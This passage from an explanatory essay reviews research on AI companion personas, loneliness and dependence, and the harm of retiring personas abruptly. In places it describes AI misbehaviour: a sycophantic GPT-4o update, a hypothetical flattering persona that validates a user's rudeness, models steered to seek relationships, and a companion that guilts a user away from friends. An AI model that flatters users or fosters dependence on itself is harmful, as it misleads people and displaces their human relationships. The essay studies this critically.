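Missing a persona shows that someone valued it, but the persona may still have been bad for them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a randomised trial that measured users' loneliness and dependence. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Everyone used GPT-4o, but the researchers varied two things:

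- **The version.** People used ordinary text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- **The conversation.** People chose their own topics, answered a daily personal prompt (such as what they were grateful for), or discussed a daily impersonal one (such as how history shaped technology).

System prompts gave the two voices their manner, so the trial tested personas made by prompting.

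At equal daily use, people who used the neutral or the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. On a 1-to-5 scale of dependence, the estimated differences from text were 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. But people chose to spend longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and comparing people at equal use leaves out any harm from that extra time.

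A more distant persona wasn't clearly safer. Among people who talked longest, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier, but also less dependent, than conversations on topics of their choice.

Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so this is a correlation, and people who were getting lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

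The participants also differed from committed companion users. Nearly three quarters had never used a companion chatbot, and most showed little dependence at the start. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the same trial, participants were paid $100. No group had a persona that contradicted itself or changed halfway through, so the trial tested an engaging manner but did not test consistency.

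### Later trials and longitudinal studies

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compares people who gave up AI assistants with people who kept them, a comparison the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. All 2,895 participants were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly chose who would do so and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. Abstaining made people less lonely and more sociable. The result concerns AI assistants in general, and the sample excluded people who would not give up an AI companion for that amount.

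Studies of companions are more mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which companions relieved loneliness for a day or a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a randomly assigned person every day worked better than texting a chatbot, but the human pairs had first met briefly in person. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students who didn't. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. These results are compatible if companions comfort people in the short term but gradually displace human company, though this association doesn't prove that companions caused the decline.

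Few studies follow a persona that the user already knows. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked 110 users of AI companions for four weeks, but had them talk once a week to a generic study bot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closest of these experiments to varying the model itself. The researchers steered a model's activations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 percentage points. The effect peaked at a moderate steering strength. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

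None of these studies randomly assigns people to models trained in different ways. Meta did this when it compared GRPO with DPO, but it measured how much people used the characters rather than the users' well-being. There is no direct evidence yet that one kind of post-training leaves companion users better off than another.

### Why people may prefer a persona that serves them worse

A user's preference is the persona they would choose, their attachment is how strong their bond with it is, and their welfare is how well their life goes. The protests over GPT-4o are evidence of preference and attachment, while the trial by Fang and colleagues measured parts of welfare.

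Users can prefer a persona that is bad for them, because it comforts them during the conversation and the harm comes later. Suppose a user asks Hanne whether he was right to walk out of his sister's birthday dinner. A flattering Hanne says he was, while a blunt Hanne says he was rude and should call his sister. He would probably prefer the flattering answer that evening. If he never calls and the siblings stop speaking, he may not blame Hanne, because he can't see how the other conversation would have turned out. He may even rely on Hanne more without his sister's company, and his attachment will then seem to show that Hanne is good for him.

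The same gap appeared when users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, and when training models to be warm made them less accurate. The abstention trial may be another case, since people wanted payment to give up AI even though it was making them lonelier. But they may have valued it for their work, and loneliness is only one part of welfare.

Strong attachment doesn't prove harm. Jones (2026), in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, interviewed a 45-year-old woman who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT. She says it helped her recover from an abusive relationship and prepare for a human one. She is also working with a therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. A single engagement score would not separate the help she describes from the worrying amount of use.

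### What researchers and companies agree on

Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, describes a workshop that Stanford held with Anthropic in November 2025. Researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI attended. A central theme was that companions should help people practise human relationships, not replace them. Linthicum treats the overall effect of companions on users as an open question, and argues that any capable chatbot can become a companion, so general assistants carry the same risks as dedicated apps.

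Participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic roleplay for adults, how much intimacy a companion should encourage, and when protection becomes paternalism. Linthicum describes these as disagreements among the participants, not between researchers and companies. The report calls for the two groups to work together because companies have the records of real use and academics have more independence.

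A company that agrees Hanne shouldn't replace a user's friends can still earn more when she does. The report says companies should resist the incentive to maximise engagement, but the experience of Replika's users shows that removing what people are attached to can also hurt them.

### When the change is itself a harm

Removing a persona overnight can harm users, even if the persona was bad for them. After Replika's update, users were so distressed that forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Jones notes that OpenAI reportedly retired GPT-4o partly because it had trouble limiting the model's potential harms. Even if that justified the decision, the company could still be responsible for how it treated people who relied on the model.

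Letting users go back to the old version eases the loss, but it defeats the purpose of replacing that version if it is dangerous. Giving notice is easier, though its benefit is uncertain. In Wu's data, posting peaked around the February 2026 retirement, which came with notice, rather than in August 2025, when the model was removed overnight. But by February the protesters had been organised for months, and this time the loss looked permanent.

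A provider can also change less of the persona. Replika's companions refused sex with a stock phrase that many users took as rejection, and coldness caused the most mourning in the experiments. A companion that declined but stayed affectionate might have hurt people less, although none of these studies tested that. If Hanne has learned to make a user feel guilty for seeing his friends, her developer should stop that at once and tell users what has changed, but can keep her brother, her job and her blunt way of talking.
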